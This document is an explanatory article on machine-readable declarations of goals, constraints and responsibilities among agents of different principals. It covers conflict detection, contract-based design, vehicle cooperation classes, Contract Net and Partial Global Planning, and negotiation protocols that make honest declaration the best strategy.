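# Machine-readable declarations of goals and constraints for multi-agent coordination

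## What a declaration contains and how declarations can clash

A machine-readable declaration is a statement of an agent's goals, constraints or responsibilities that other agents can read. An agent here is a program, robot or vehicle that acts with some independence on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. When agents of different principals share a road, a warehouse or a power supply, declarations let them discover incompatible plans before any of them acts. Engineers have tried this since the 1980s, first with sensor networks, later with website privacy policies, delivery drones, telecom networks and factories, and in 2026 with programs that write code or buy goods.

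When two programs in one company conflict, their owner can decide which gives way. No one can impose such a decision in a multi-principal setting. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposal for a coordination protocol, describes this as a setting where two or more independent principals each have an agent and none has authority over the others' agents.

When agents keep their goals private, a clash tends to go unnoticed until it does damage. Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff (2026), in *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems*, call it a "silent conflict" when two factory agents separately receive contradictory objectives and the contradiction is discovered only once the plant misses a target or exceeds a physical limit. Engineers used to catch such clashes when they put a plant together, and operators caught others by watching it run, but autonomy removes those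 people from the process. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, point out that by the time a user notices an unwanted result, other agents may already have acted on it, so someone has to work out which actions to undo. Such harm can occur even when no agent malfunctions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework from 2026, describes agents that each pursue their task as specified while the collective outcome gets worse.

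Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, recorded more than 2,500 runs in which language-model agents worked for different principals, over 488 scenarios that ranged from legal work to contract negotiation. Each agent had its own documents and credentials and could reach the others only by message. When one agent handed part of a task to another, limits such as price ceilings and approval gates were frequently lost or changed. Records also disagreed even after one party had told the other the right fact. In one case, an agent named the correct computer in its prose but entered a decoy in the field that counted. No agent in any run went back to a source to check a peer's factual claim. The researchers built these scenarios to expose failures, so the frequencies may not carry over to deployed systems. Still, agents in successful runs compared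 their entries line by line before filing them, and a shared, structured declaration would make roughly this kind of check routine.

### The parts of a declaration

No standard specifies what a declaration must contain, and existing systems differ widely. The table uses five parts to compare those systems, though none of them follows this format. In the example, a fish seller and a greengrocer both want a depot's only refrigerated van on the same day.

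| Part | Meaning | Fish seller's agent | Greengrocer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A state of affairs that the agent is trying to bring about or keep | Fish at three restaurants | Tomatoes at the market |
| Constraint | A condition that the agent's actions or their results must satisfy | Load space at no more than 4 °C | Load space at no less than 8 °C |
| Responsibility | An outcome or action that a named agent answers for to another party | Return the van to the depot on time | Return the van to the depot on time |
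| Conditions of validity | The scope (the resources, places and times that the declaration covers) and any circumstances it depends on | This van, 8:00 to 11:00 | This van, 10:00 to 13:00 |
| Version | A mark that tells readers which statement is the latest | 1 | 1 |

Real formats only partly match this list. Markaj and colleagues describe an intention by its goal, a solution in general terms, requirements, a context and a record of where the intention came from. Their requirements correspond to constraints and their context to conditions of validity, but they include no element for responsibility. In the protocol that Qian and colleagues propose, an announced intent has an objective, a scope, a priority, a time limit and, optionally, the information on which the agent based its plan. Compared with the list above, the protocol adds priority but has no separate element for constraints.

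### Conflict and divergence

A conflict is a set of declarations that no course of events can satisfy together, given the facts of the situation. For facts $F$ and declarations $D_1$ to $D_n$, logicians write this as

$$\{F, D_1, \dots, D_n\} \models \text{false}$$

which means that all of them together imply a contradiction. In the van example, suppose that both loads would fit in the van at once. Between 10:00 and 11:00 the load space would then have to be at no more than 4 °C and at no less than 8 °C, and it has only one temperature at a time.

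Under this definition, whether two declarations clash depends on the facts. With a second van, or a partition between two compartments, the same two declarations would be compatible. So the agents have to agree on the facts as well as exchange declarations. If only one of them believes that the van has a partition, they will disagree about whether their declarations clash.

Checking for overlapping scopes takes less work. Qian and colleagues list overlap as a category of conflict, alongside contradictory goals, contradictory assumptions, broken dependencies and competition for resources. But it is more a warning sign than a strict conflict. For example, two fish sellers who both need the van cold could share it from 10:00 to 11:00 without trouble.

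Many clashes arise only in certain circumstances. Axel van Lamsweerde and other specialists in requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system must do before anyone builds it, call this weaker form divergence, to separate it from outright conflict. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, illustrate it with a pump in a mine. One goal is that the pump runs when the water is high. Another is that the pump stays off when there is methane in the mine. On most days both goals are easy to meet. They clash when high water and methane occur together, and that combination is the *boundary condition*. In their definition, goals $G_1$ to $G_n$ diverge when there is a boundary condition $B$ that meets three tests:

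- The goals, the facts about the domain and $B$ together imply a contradiction.
- If any one goal drops out, the contradiction disappears. (This also guarantees that $B$ is something that can happen in the domain.)
- $B$ is not just the statement that the goals fail, which would make the first test trivially true.

A coordinator, a service that receives declarations, compares them and reports conflicts, therefore needs to do more than check whether some course of events satisfies all the declarations. That check would pass the pump goals, because a mine in which water and methane never coincide satisfies both. The coordinator must also search for situations that make the goals conflict, such as water and methane occurring together. Degiovanni and colleagues do this with a program that builds a finite graph of all the ways to satisfy the goals, then looks for situations outside the graph.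 Each situation it finds must still be checked against the second test. The method works on goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements with words such as "always" and "eventually", so somebody must first translate ordinary sentences into it.

### Assumptions, guarantees and tasks that nobody answers for

Agents with compatible goals and constraints can still fail if one relies on something that another never undertook to provide. Contract-based design, a branch of systems engineering, makes that reliance explicit. A contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee that binds the component only while the assumption holds. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, call a contract consistent if some implementation can meet it and compatible if some environment is legal for it. They argue that engineers who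 write down their assumptions discover incompatibilities early, rather than when they put the parts together, and that contracts also establish which supplier is responsible for what.

In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) simulated a warehouse robot that must drive 12 metres to a dock while staying at least 0.40 m away from a worker who crosses its path. The robot's perception software guarantees to locate the worker to within 0.30 m, but only if the robot turns no faster than 0.8 radians per second while a person is in view. The localisation software and the drive have turning limits too. The system still needs a controller to convert a planned path into speed and turning commands. An engineer who specifies the controller from the mission alone (speed, clearance, docking) leaves out both the error margins and the turning limits.

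Damera and colleagues compute what the missing piece owes instead of leaving an engineer to guess it. Let the whole system have assumption $A_s$ and guarantee $G_s$, and let its neighbours together have $A_n$ and $G_n$. The most permissive requirement that still protects the system, which the theory calls the *quotient*, is then

$$\text{assume } A_s \cap G_n, \qquad \text{guarantee } G_s \cap A_n \text{ while that assumption holds.}$$

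The controller may rely on the system's environment and on the neighbours' guarantees. It must meet the system's guarantees to the outside world and keep all of the neighbours' assumptions true. A mission-only specification omits $A_n$.

The researchers tested both requirements on 384 controller designs, after tightening the computed one so that it referred only to signals available to the controller. Of the 112 designs that met the mission-only requirement, 88 broke the system requirement once the neighbours performed at the limits of their contracts. Only 12 designs met the computed requirement, and none of them broke the system requirement. But 24 of the 112 designs were safe, so the computed requirement must have excluded at least 12 safe ones. Ordinary testing would have missed the problem in one of the unsafe designs, which kept the worker safe in all 30 standard scenarios. It violated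 the clearance only in a setting that the researchers had searched for, where it did so in 6 of 22 runs and came within 0.14 m of the worker. These results come from one simulated robot, and one team could read every contract. Agents that belong to different companies depend on each other to publish their assumptions.

Declarations can also leave a task that no agent is responsible for, and a search for conflicts will miss this fault. Even if every declaration is satisfiable and every agent does what it declared, the outcome they all need may never come about. To find such a gap, a coordinator has to check whether that outcome would follow if every agent fulfilled its responsibilities. Designers of a single system can prevent gaps by splitting each goal into smaller ones until each can be assigned to a single agent, as Degiovanni and colleagues describe. Independent principals have no common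 designer to do this. In one run that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, an agent on an antitrust matter listed an expert's report and a data file as "not provided" when agents it had never contacted held both.

### The van again, and three loads on one supply

Suppose the greengrocer's agent moves its booking to 11:00–14:00. The bookings no longer overlap, so a coordinator that has only the two declarations and the number of vans reports no conflict. But warming the load space from 4 °C to 8 °C takes 30 minutes. The fish seller needs it cold until 11:00, so the tomatoes cannot go in before 11:30.

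Neither agent declared the warm-up time, and perhaps neither knew it. Once it is added to the facts, the two declarations conflict again. The failure can also be described in terms of contracts, since the greengrocer's agent assumes a van at 8 °C on handover while the fish seller's agent guarantees only that the van will be back. There is also a gap, because no agent is responsible for warming the van. A start at 11:30 or a return at 10:30 would solve the problem, provided that someone takes on the warming.

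An extra fact can rule out possible courses of events but can never add any. Later facts can therefore reveal a conflict where the coordinator had found none, but they can't overturn a finding of conflict that was based on true facts.

The number of declarations the coordinator compares at once also matters. Suppose three agents each draw 4 kW from a 10 kW supply. Any two of them draw 8 kW, which is within the limit, but all three draw 12 kW. A coordinator that checks the declarations only in pairs will find no conflict in any of the three pairs, and the supply will fail when all three agents draw power at once.

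Checking every possible group is impractical, since 20 agents form 190 pairs but more than a million groups of two or more. For a single capacity limit and steady loads, the coordinator can instead add up everything that is running each time a new load starts. Mixed constraints on temperatures, routes and deadlines are harder, because the coordinator must search for one schedule that satisfies them all. Once it finds a conflict, it still has to work out which agents are involved. In the power example, any one of the three agents could resolve the conflict by waiting, so all three have a place in the negotiation. A joint check also gives the agents less privacy than a pairwise check, because some party or shared record must hold all three declarations, while two agents can compare theirs directly.

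### Settling a conflict and revising a declaration

In a negotiation, agents exchange proposals to find declarations that they all accept. In the simplest kind, they make offers and counter-offers. For example, the greengrocer's agent offers to start at 11:30, and the fish seller's agent replies that it could return the van at 10:30 if the greengrocer pays for an extra driver. Researchers have designed concession protocols, which fix who must concede next, and have studied when an agent gains by lying about its goals. The agents can also bring in a mediator, which receives both sides' limits and proposes a solution that either side may refuse. A mediator can find a deal that neither agent would have offered because doing so might make it look weak, but both have to trust the mediator with their limits.

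A priority rule avoids negotiation by fixing in advance whose declaration gives way, for instance that chilled fish goes before vegetables. This is fast and predictable but can be wasteful, because the greengrocer loses the van for the morning even if the fish seller could have returned it early without any loss. Escalation passes an unresolved conflict to a party with authority to decide it, such as the depot manager. Independent principals are subject to that authority only if they have accepted it, so Qian and colleagues allow conflicts to be resolved only by mutual agreement, a policy the principals adopted beforehand, or an arbiter they have agreed on.

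However a clash is resolved, at least one declaration usually has to be revised. An agent can amend a declaration (a start at 11:30 instead of 11:00), replace it with a new one, or withdraw it. A declaration can also expire automatically at a set time. Qian and colleagues provide for all four. Expiry guards against what Markaj and colleagues call stale intent, where a system keeps working towards an objective after the reason for it has gone, for example when a customer has cancelled the order.

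An agent that revises its declaration to loosen a constraint cannot create a new conflict, because any schedule that worked before still works. Tightening a constraint can create one, so the coordinator has to check again. Withdrawing a goal is harmless, but if an agent withdraws a responsibility that others were counting on, they are left relying on something no one is responsible for, even though no declarations contradict each other. This is one reason for agents to turn important responsibilities into commitments, which are public obligations that one agent owes another if a condition holds.

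### How much to declare: the SAE J3216 classes

Agents need not share everything, and road vehicles offer a scale of how much they share. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) is an information report on messages between vehicles, other road users and roadside equipment. SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineering, first issued the report as J3216 in 2020 and revised it in April 2025. The 2021 edition has four cooperation classes, A to D. FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, ranks them by increasing cooperation.

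In Class A, status sharing, a vehicle transmits its position or speed and what its sensors detect. The slogan in FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) is "Here I am, and here is what I see." A device at a crossing might report an approaching pedestrian. These messages contain no goal or constraint, so they are not declarations in the sense used here, but they supply the shared facts needed to tell whether declarations conflict.

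In Class B, vehicles also share what they plan to do. For example, a car announces a lane change and another slows down to make room. The receiver is free to ignore the message, according to FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024), and every vehicle must still drive competently whatever the others do.

Negotiation begins at Class C, agreement seeking ("Let's do this together"). Vehicles exchange plans and accept or reject them, and a vehicle may propose a plan for another vehicle as well as for itself. According to FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025), a participant may still depart from the planned action, so accepting a plan does not guarantee that a vehicle will follow it.

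In Class D, a road authority or fleet operations centre gives specific orders and the vehicle carries them out ("I will do as directed"). FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) bases this on a prior understanding that the vehicle will obey certain commands in certain circumstances. Even at this more cooperative end of the scale, the vehicle may reveal little about its own goals when it receives an order, because its principal has already accepted whose instructions prevail.

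## Vehicle-tracking sensors that exchanged and revised their plans

No single sensor can follow a vehicle across a large area, so the computers in a sensor network have to share work and results. Around 1980, researchers began simulating such networks to learn how the computers could do this without a central controller. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) proposed a form of tendering in which one computer advertises a task, others offer to do it, and the advertiser chooses among the offers.

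### Announcing and awarding a task

The computer that advertises a task is its manager, and the one that wins it is the contractor. These roles apply only to that task, so a contractor can split the task and become the manager of the parts.

Smith's worked example is a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic. Some of its computers have plenty of processing power but no sensors, while others have sensors but little processing power. Computer 25, one of the powerful ones, needs signals to work on:

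1. Computer 25 broadcasts an announcement that gives the type of task, its own position and a deadline for bids.
2. The announcement also sets eligibility conditions. A bidder must have a sensor and must be in area A.
3. Each eligible computer ranks the announcements it has received by the distance to the manager. Just before the nearest manager's deadline it sends a bid, which gives its position and lists its sensors. Computer 42 lists three.
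4. Computer 25 picks a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensor types. It sends computer 42 an award that names two of the three sensors.
5. Computer 42 returns its results in interim reports or a final one. Computer 25 can end the contract early.

The eligibility conditions are constraints, and the award gives computer 42 a responsibility. Managers choose sensors for good coverage, while sensors choose managers that are close by. Smith argues that giving each task a numerical priority would generally not be enough to rank them, because doing so assumes that all the computers agree on what matters and that one number can express it.

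Smith calls this process negotiation, but a bidder has little room to bargain. It can request that the award include something it lacks, such as a program for analysing signals. The manager has more freedom to revise. If an announcement attracts no bids, the manager can request immediate replies, and each computer then reports that it is busy, is ineligible or ranked the task too low. The manager can loosen its conditions if all of them are ineligible, or wait and announce the task again if they are busy.

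An announcement describes the work but not the reason for it. If the managers of two neighbouring areas each assigned sensors to follow a lorry near their shared border, they could not tell from the messages whether it was the same lorry.

Tasks from different managers can also compete for one contractor. Bids are binding and a computer may have several outstanding, so it can win several contracts at once. Computers in Smith's simulator handled contracts in order of arrival, so an urgent task could wait behind a less important one. To put urgent tasks first, the designer would need criteria for urgency and a way to express them in the computers' common language. Smith was still working on this, and considered the protocol best suited to problems that split into relatively independent subtasks.

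### Exchanging plans

Victor Lesser's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst studied how agents could coordinate interdependent work, such as tracking different parts of one vehicle's path. *The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed*, by Lesser and Corkill, describes the group's main tool, a simulator for comparing network designs on an abstracted version of vehicle monitoring. Its agents exchanged partial results because none had all the information it needed. Lesser (1991) recounts how the group tried to stop such agents from working against each other. One method gave each agent a fixed place in an organisation. A later method, Partial Global Planning, had agents tell each other their current plans.

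Suppose a lorry drives from west to east through agent A's area and then agent B's, which overlap in the middle. Each agent has three stretches of road to analyse, at 10 seconds per stretch. A plans to start in the far west and B in the far east, and both plan to finish with the overlap.

Each agent first summarises its plan. A's full plan contains many small signal-processing steps, but its summary has only the goal (the lorry's track through the west), the order of the three stretches and rough finishing times of 10, 20 and 30 seconds. The agents then exchange summaries under an arrangement made beforehand, which determines who sends them to whom and may put one agent in charge of planning for the others.

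The summaries show that the two tracks would meet in the overlap, so they may belong to one lorry. If so, the agents' separate goals are parts of the larger goal of producing a single track across both areas. The plan for this larger goal, called a partial global plan, covers more than one agent but need not cover the whole network.

Both agents intend to analyse the overlap. Both plans can go ahead, so they don't conflict, but the duplication would waste 10 seconds of one agent's time. The agents therefore reorder their activities, with B analysing the overlap first and A leaving it out. At 10 seconds, B tells A where the lorry crossed from one area to the other, which helps A ignore stray noises in its remaining stretch.

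The plan also sets out who sends which result and when. A will send its track to B at 20 seconds, and B will join the two tracks after finishing its own at 30 seconds. Together, the two agents now spend 50 seconds on analysis instead of 60, and A is free for other work 10 seconds sooner.

### When a changed plan is worth announcing

These times are only estimates. If A's track will be ready at 21 seconds instead of 20, A can announce the change so that both agents revise the shared plan, or it can say nothing and let its partner work from a slightly outdated plan. Durfee and Lesser (1988), in *Predictability Versus Responsiveness*, describe this as a balance between being predictable enough for other agents to plan around and responsive enough to cope with the unexpected. In Partial Global Planning, the designer adjusts this balance by setting a tolerance, and an agent announces only changes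 that exceed it.

Suppose three agents share a plan, and one has to deliver ten results to another. Nine results are 1 second late and one is 30 seconds late. Whenever the sender announces a delay, all three agents spend 2 seconds replanning, and the receiver does other useful work in the meantime. If the sender doesn't announce the delay, the receiver waits.

| Rule for announcing | Announcements | Time spent replanning | Time spent waiting | Total lost |
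|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every delay | 10 | 60 s | 0 s | 60 s |
| Delays over 5 seconds | 1 | 6 s | 9 s | 15 s |
| No delays | 0 | 0 s | 39 s | 39 s |

An announcement here costs 6 seconds in all, so it pays only for delays longer than that. In general, if $w$ agents would each wait for the length of the delay $d$, and $n$ agents would each spend time $r$ on replanning, an announcement pays when

$$w\,d > n\,r$$

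If twenty agents had to replan after every announcement, each announcement would take up 40 seconds, and even the 30-second delay would not be worth announcing, so it helps to know which agents a change affects and tell only them.

Durfee and Lesser used a simulated network to test different balances between precise coordination and less frequent revision. Looking back on the results, *Challenges for Multi-Agent Coordination Theory Based on Empirical Observations* (Lesser and Corkill, 2014) reports that a wider tolerance made coordination less precise, because the shared plan no longer matched the details of what each agent was doing. A wider tolerance could still be the better choice, because frequent revision took effort and caused delays.

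In one case, a wider tolerance remained better even when the researchers ignored that overhead. The formula above can't account for this, since with $r = 0$ it would favour announcing every delay. With a narrower tolerance, the plan changed on every cycle, so agents kept going back over their work. For example, B might drop a half-finished job when A reported a delay, then return to it a moment later when A caught up.

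That is a single case, but Lesser and Corkill report similar findings from other problems. In a 1979 study of traffic lights, each light repeatedly adjusted its timing to suit its neighbours while they were adjusting theirs, so each was responding to settings that were about to change. Performance improved when the researchers limited the size of each change, gave some neighbours' information priority over others', or varied how often the lights updated. In another study, on agents that solve a set of constraints together, deliberately delaying messages improved performance and reduced network traffic.

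Lesser and Corkill's intuition is that slower updates give groups of agents time to work out consistent pieces of a solution, which then guide the rest of the search. As of 2014, they knew of no formal theory that explained how outdated information affects a network of agents, so designers had to find out by experiment how much of it to tolerate.

Agents can also often manage with fewer messages than the links between their tasks suggest. Lesser and Corkill describe one line of work that started from an optimal plan in which each agent reported its state at every step. Researchers found that many of the reports were unnecessary, at least in examples with two agents. They could remove far more, with only a slightly worse result, by having each agent guess the other's likely state from its known policy.

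### Making the relations between tasks explicit

Partial Global Planning grew out of vehicle tracking, where a program can tell from positions and times that two tracks might join. To coordinate other kinds of work, agents need a general way to describe how one task affects another. Decker (1995), in *Environment Centered Analysis and Design of Coordination Mechanisms*, treats coordination as the management of such interdependencies. The task language TÆMS (Task Analysis, Environment Modeling and Simulation) describes them explicitly:

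- One task *enables* another if the second cannot succeed until the first is done. For example, an agent cannot join two tracks before both exist.
- One task *facilitates*, or helps, another if it makes the second faster or its result better, as when B tells A where the lorry crossed over.
- One task *hinders* another if it makes the second slower or its result worse. A noisy generator that charges one sensor's battery might do this to the sensor beside it.

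Each task also has an expected duration and a quality, a number for how good its result is. In a later version of the language, links from other tasks multiply the quality. If a task would have quality $q_0$ on its own, and each link $l$ contributes a factor $\lambda_l$, the task achieves

$$q = q_0 \prod_l \lambda_l$$

provided that it starts and finishes within its permitted times. Otherwise it achieves nothing. Suppose that identifying the lorry has a quality of 10 on its own, that a hint from a neighbour multiplies this by 1.5 and that the generator multiplies it by 0.8. The result is 12 if the agent meets its deadline and 0 if it does not.

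In Generalized Partial Global Planning (GPGP), the successor to Partial Global Planning, agents turn these relations into promises, called commitments. If A's track enables B to identify the lorry, A commits to deliver a track of at least a certain quality by a certain time. B's scheduler can then treat that time as the earliest start for its own task. If A finds it can no longer keep the commitment, it has to tell B, and both reschedule. Later agent languages used the word "commitment" for public obligations.

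Explicit relations also help an agent decide when to announce a change. Suppose A has promised its track by the 20-second mark, and B then needs 10 seconds to identify the lorry and must finish by the 40-second mark. B can start as late as 30 seconds, so it would still meet its deadline if A were 5 seconds late, but not if A were 12 seconds late. An agent that knows the relation and the deadline can therefore work out a tolerance for each promise, whereas a single tolerance for the whole network would be too strict for some promises and too loose for others. Some later schedulers built this slack into the plan by keeping a range of possible start times for each activity, so a small delay often required no new schedule.

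*Coordinated Negotiated Search*, the final report on a research contract, describes GPGP as the first architecture for coordinating agents in real time that was not tied to one kind of problem. GPGP is a family of algorithms from which a designer picks a strategy to suit the setting. Decker says it offers a choice because many researchers had found that no single mechanism was best in every environment.

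According to Lesser and Corkill, simple strategies work quite well when agents have very little or far too much to do, or when their behaviour is hard to predict. Elaborate coordination is worthwhile between these extremes. They mention one apparent exception, a task-allocation problem in which Decker showed that more sophisticated strategies did better when some agents had many more tasks than others. But those agents could find out how the work was distributed before choosing a strategy, so they did not have to deal with unexpected variation.

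### Agents with a common aim

GPGP mainly schedules activities that the agents already intend to carry out. It does not help them decide whose goals should prevail, a question that rarely arises for sensors building one traffic map. Durfee notes in *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning* that such research typically assumes the agents already have reason to work together. In the lorry example, A hands the whole overlap to B, and B requests nothing in return because both are there to produce the same track.

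The agents also accept each other's declarations without checking them. In the Contract Net, a manager accepts a bidder's list of sensors, and in the later designs an agent accepts its partner's estimated times. Smith's protocol lets a manager detect that a contractor has failed and announce the task again, but it has no protection against a contractor that deliberately misreports what it can do.

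If A and B belonged to rival companies, A could gain by misreporting, for instance by exaggerating how long the overlap would take so that B took it on. A could also exploit the tolerance for unannounced changes by delivering every result as late as the tolerance allowed and using the extra time for its own work. B could not distinguish this from ordinary delay.

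## Postmen who trade letters: when stating a goal honestly pays

A company can't dictate how its rivals program their agents, but the companies can agree on the rules by which those agents negotiate. In their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin asked whether some rules would make honesty the best policy for every agent. They used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

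### Letters, deals and savings

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's best-known example comes from *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (1989). Two agents arrive at a post office, each with a bag of letters to deliver before returning. Only the distance walked counts against an agent, and the two may swap letters before they set out.

*Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) defines the general case, a *task-oriented domain*. It consists of a set of possible tasks, a list of agents and a cost function $c$, which gives the lowest cost at which one agent can carry out a given set of tasks. Adding tasks never lowers the cost, and agents don't interfere with each other's work. Each agent's goal is to complete its own list of tasks, which it can always do alone.

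A deal redistributes the tasks. If agent $i$ arrives with tasks $T_i$ and the deal gives it tasks $D_i$, its utility is the cost it saves:

$$U_i = c(T_i) - c(D_i)$$

A deal is in the *negotiation set* if it leaves neither agent worse off than working alone and no other deal would make one agent better off without making the other worse off.

Suppose three separate roads lead from the post office to a mill 7 km away, a farm 4 km away and a dock 2 km away. Both agents have letters for the mill and the dock, and A also has one for the farm. Alone, A would walk 26 km and B 18 km. The negotiation set has six deals:

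| A visits | B visits | A saves | B saves | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | Mill, dock | 18 km | 0 km | 0 |
| Farm, dock | Mill | 14 km | 4 km | 56 |
| Mill | Farm, dock | 12 km | 6 km | 72 |
| Mill, dock | Farm | 8 km | 10 km | 80 |
| Mill, farm | Dock | 4 km | 14 km | 56 |
| All three | None | 0 km | 18 km | 0 |

Every deal saves 18 km in total, so the agents have only the division to argue about.

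### Who concedes next

In each round of the *monotonic concession protocol*, both agents make an offer simultaneously. An agent may repeat its last offer or demand less, but never more. They reach a deal as soon as one agent's offer gives the other at least what it asked for. If both repeat their last offers in the same round, the negotiation breaks down and each delivers its own letters.

The protocol leaves open who should concede. Zlotkin and Rosenschein took a rule from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, who in 1930 compared how much each side would lose by giving in with how much it would lose in a breakdown. If $a$ is A's current offer and $b$ is B's, A's willingness to risk a breakdown is

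$$\text{Risk}_A = \frac{U_A(a) - U_A(b)}{U_A(a)}$$

The agent with the lower figure has more to lose from a breakdown, so it concedes. It makes the smallest concession that will require the other agent to concede next. If the figures are equal, both concede.

In the example, A opens with the first row of the table and B with the last. Each would save nothing under the other's offer, so both figures are 1 and both agents concede, A to the second row and B to the fifth. The figures are equal again, at 0.71, so A moves to the third row and B to the fourth. Now A's figure is $(12-8)/12 = 0.33$ and B's is $(10-6)/10 = 0.40$, so A concedes and they settle on the fourth row.

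That row also has the largest product of savings. The reason is that $\text{Risk}_A < \text{Risk}_B$ can be rearranged into

$$U_A(a)\,U_B(a) < U_A(b)\,U_B(b)$$

The agent whose offer has the smaller product must therefore concede, and its rival has to concede next only if the new offer has a larger product than the rival's. The products increase until one offer reaches the maximum. John Nash had already singled out this deal on other grounds. When outcomes vary continuously, it is the only deal that satisfies his five conditions for a fair solution, which include that nothing is wasted and that agents in identical positions get the same. Letters can't be divided, so Zlotkin and Rosenschein adopt the deal as a reasonable outcome without claiming that Nash's proof fully applies.

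Zeuthen's strategy has a weakness at the last step. If the two figures are equal and one more concession would end the negotiation, each agent does better by standing firm while the other concedes. If both stand firm, they get nothing. Zlotkin and Rosenschein fixed this by having each agent concede with a calculated probability at that point. The revised strategy is an equilibrium, meaning that if one designer uses it, the other can't gain by using a different strategy. There is still some chance that the negotiation breaks down.

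An agent does not need to keep an equilibrium strategy secret. Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025) recall in *Fetch.ai* that, with some protocols of this kind, an agent could share its program code knowing that its opponent would gain nothing from reading it. Sharing the code would even help by preventing misunderstandings.

### A hidden letter, a phantom and a decoy

So far each agent has known the other's letters. If they can't see each other's letters, the agents can declare them simultaneously and then negotiate as if the declarations were true. An agent could then lie by hiding a letter, inventing a *phantom* letter that it can't produce, or inventing a *decoy* that it can write on the spot if the other agent asks for it.

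The hidden letter example uses a ring road 8 km long that passes the post office. A has one letter for a house 1 km clockwise from the office and another for a house 3 km anticlockwise. B has a letter for the house exactly halfway round. Each would walk 8 km alone, but one trip round the ring delivers all three letters. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who makes the trip, and each saves 4 km on average.

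Now A declares only the letter for the house 3 km away, a trip of 6 km. No deal can send A to B's house, because A would then walk 8 km, more than the 6 km its declared letter requires. B therefore has to go round the ring, and can drop off A's declared letter on the way. A walks 2 km to deliver the hidden letter, and B never finds out about it. A saves 6 km and B saves nothing.

This lie works because the agents can divide the letters in only a few ways, and a small change in the declaration tips them from one division to another. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's remedy is to let deals assign tasks by lottery. In an *all-or-nothing* deal, one agent delivers everything, and the agents negotiate over the odds. The protocol then gives both agents the same expected saving, according to what they declared:

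$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[c(T_A) + c(T_B) - c(T_A \cup T_B)\right]$$

If A hides the same letter under this rule, the agents settle on a 3/8 chance that A does the whole round. Otherwise, A still has to walk 2 km to deliver the hidden letter. Its expected walk is 4.25 km, so it saves 3.75 km, less than the 4 km it would have saved by being honest. The lie also reduces B's saving to 3 km.

An agent can gain by claiming a phantom letter, one that doesn't exist. Suppose one road leads to a house 1 km away and another to a house 2 km away, and agents A and B both have letters for both houses. Each would walk 6 km to deliver them alone. If both are honest, they take one house each and toss a coin for the nearer one, which saves each of them 3 km on average. But suppose A claims to have another letter for a house 3 km beyond the nearer one. B can't be expected to deliver it, because the round trip is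 8 km, more than B would walk alone. A therefore gets the road with the nearer house, walks 1 km to it, turns back and saves 4 km. B saves 2 km.

With an all-or-nothing lottery, inventing the letter raises A's chance of doing the whole round to 3/4. A's real saving drops to 1.5 km even if nobody punishes A. A quarter of the time, B has to do the round, asks for the letter and discovers that it does not exist.

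On some maps, an agent can still gain from a decoy under this lottery. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, A's own round takes 6 km, B's takes 4 km and a joint round takes 7 km. Honest agents would each save 1.5 km on average. A instead declares a letter that doesn't exist, addressed to a house it passes anyway, so its own round stays at 6 km. The best joint route does not pass that house, and the detour brings the joint round to 9 km. This shrinks the declared savings and lowers A's chance of doing the joint round from 9/14 to 11/18. If A is chosen, it skips the detour. If B is chosen, A writes the letter and B walks the full 9 km. A's average saving rises to 1.72 km while B's drops to 0.5 km, and B has no way to expose the lie.

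If A's round is longer than B's, A can add decoys along its own route without knowing any of B's letters. According to the proof, this may help A and can never harm it.

### Which cost functions reward honesty

Whether a lie pays depends on how costs combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three classes of domain, each a special case of the one before:

- In a *subadditive* domain, doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately: $c(X \cup Y) \le c(X) + c(Y)$. The postmen qualify because they return to the office. If they could stop at the last house, two houses 1 km away in opposite directions would cost 1 km each but 3 km together.
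- In a *concave* domain, extra tasks never cost more to an agent that already has more to do. The map with the decoy fails this test, since the decoy adds nothing to A's round and 2 km to the larger joint round. Database queries pass it, and so do postmen whose roads branch like a tree and never form a loop.
- In a *modular* domain, only the overlap matters: $c(X \cup Y) = c(X) + c(Y) - c(X \cap Y)$. Sending faxes is an example if each number costs a fixed amount to dial, however many faxes go through. So is the map with the mill, the farm and the dock.

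The table shows when an agent can gain by lying to an honest partner. "Can pay" means the lie helps in at least one situation.

| Domain | Deals allowed | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | No lottery | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing lottery | Never pays | Never pays if penalised | Can pay |
| Subadditive | Any lottery | Can pay | Never pays if penalised | Can pay |
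| Concave | No lottery | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| Concave | All-or-nothing lottery | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Concave | Any lottery | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | No lottery | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | All-or-nothing lottery | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular | Any lottery | Can pay | Never pays | Never pays |

In concave domains, a decoy raises the apparent cost of A's own list by at least as much as it raises the apparent cost of the joint list, so by the formula above, B's saving can't fall. The total that the two can really save has not grown, so A can't gain.

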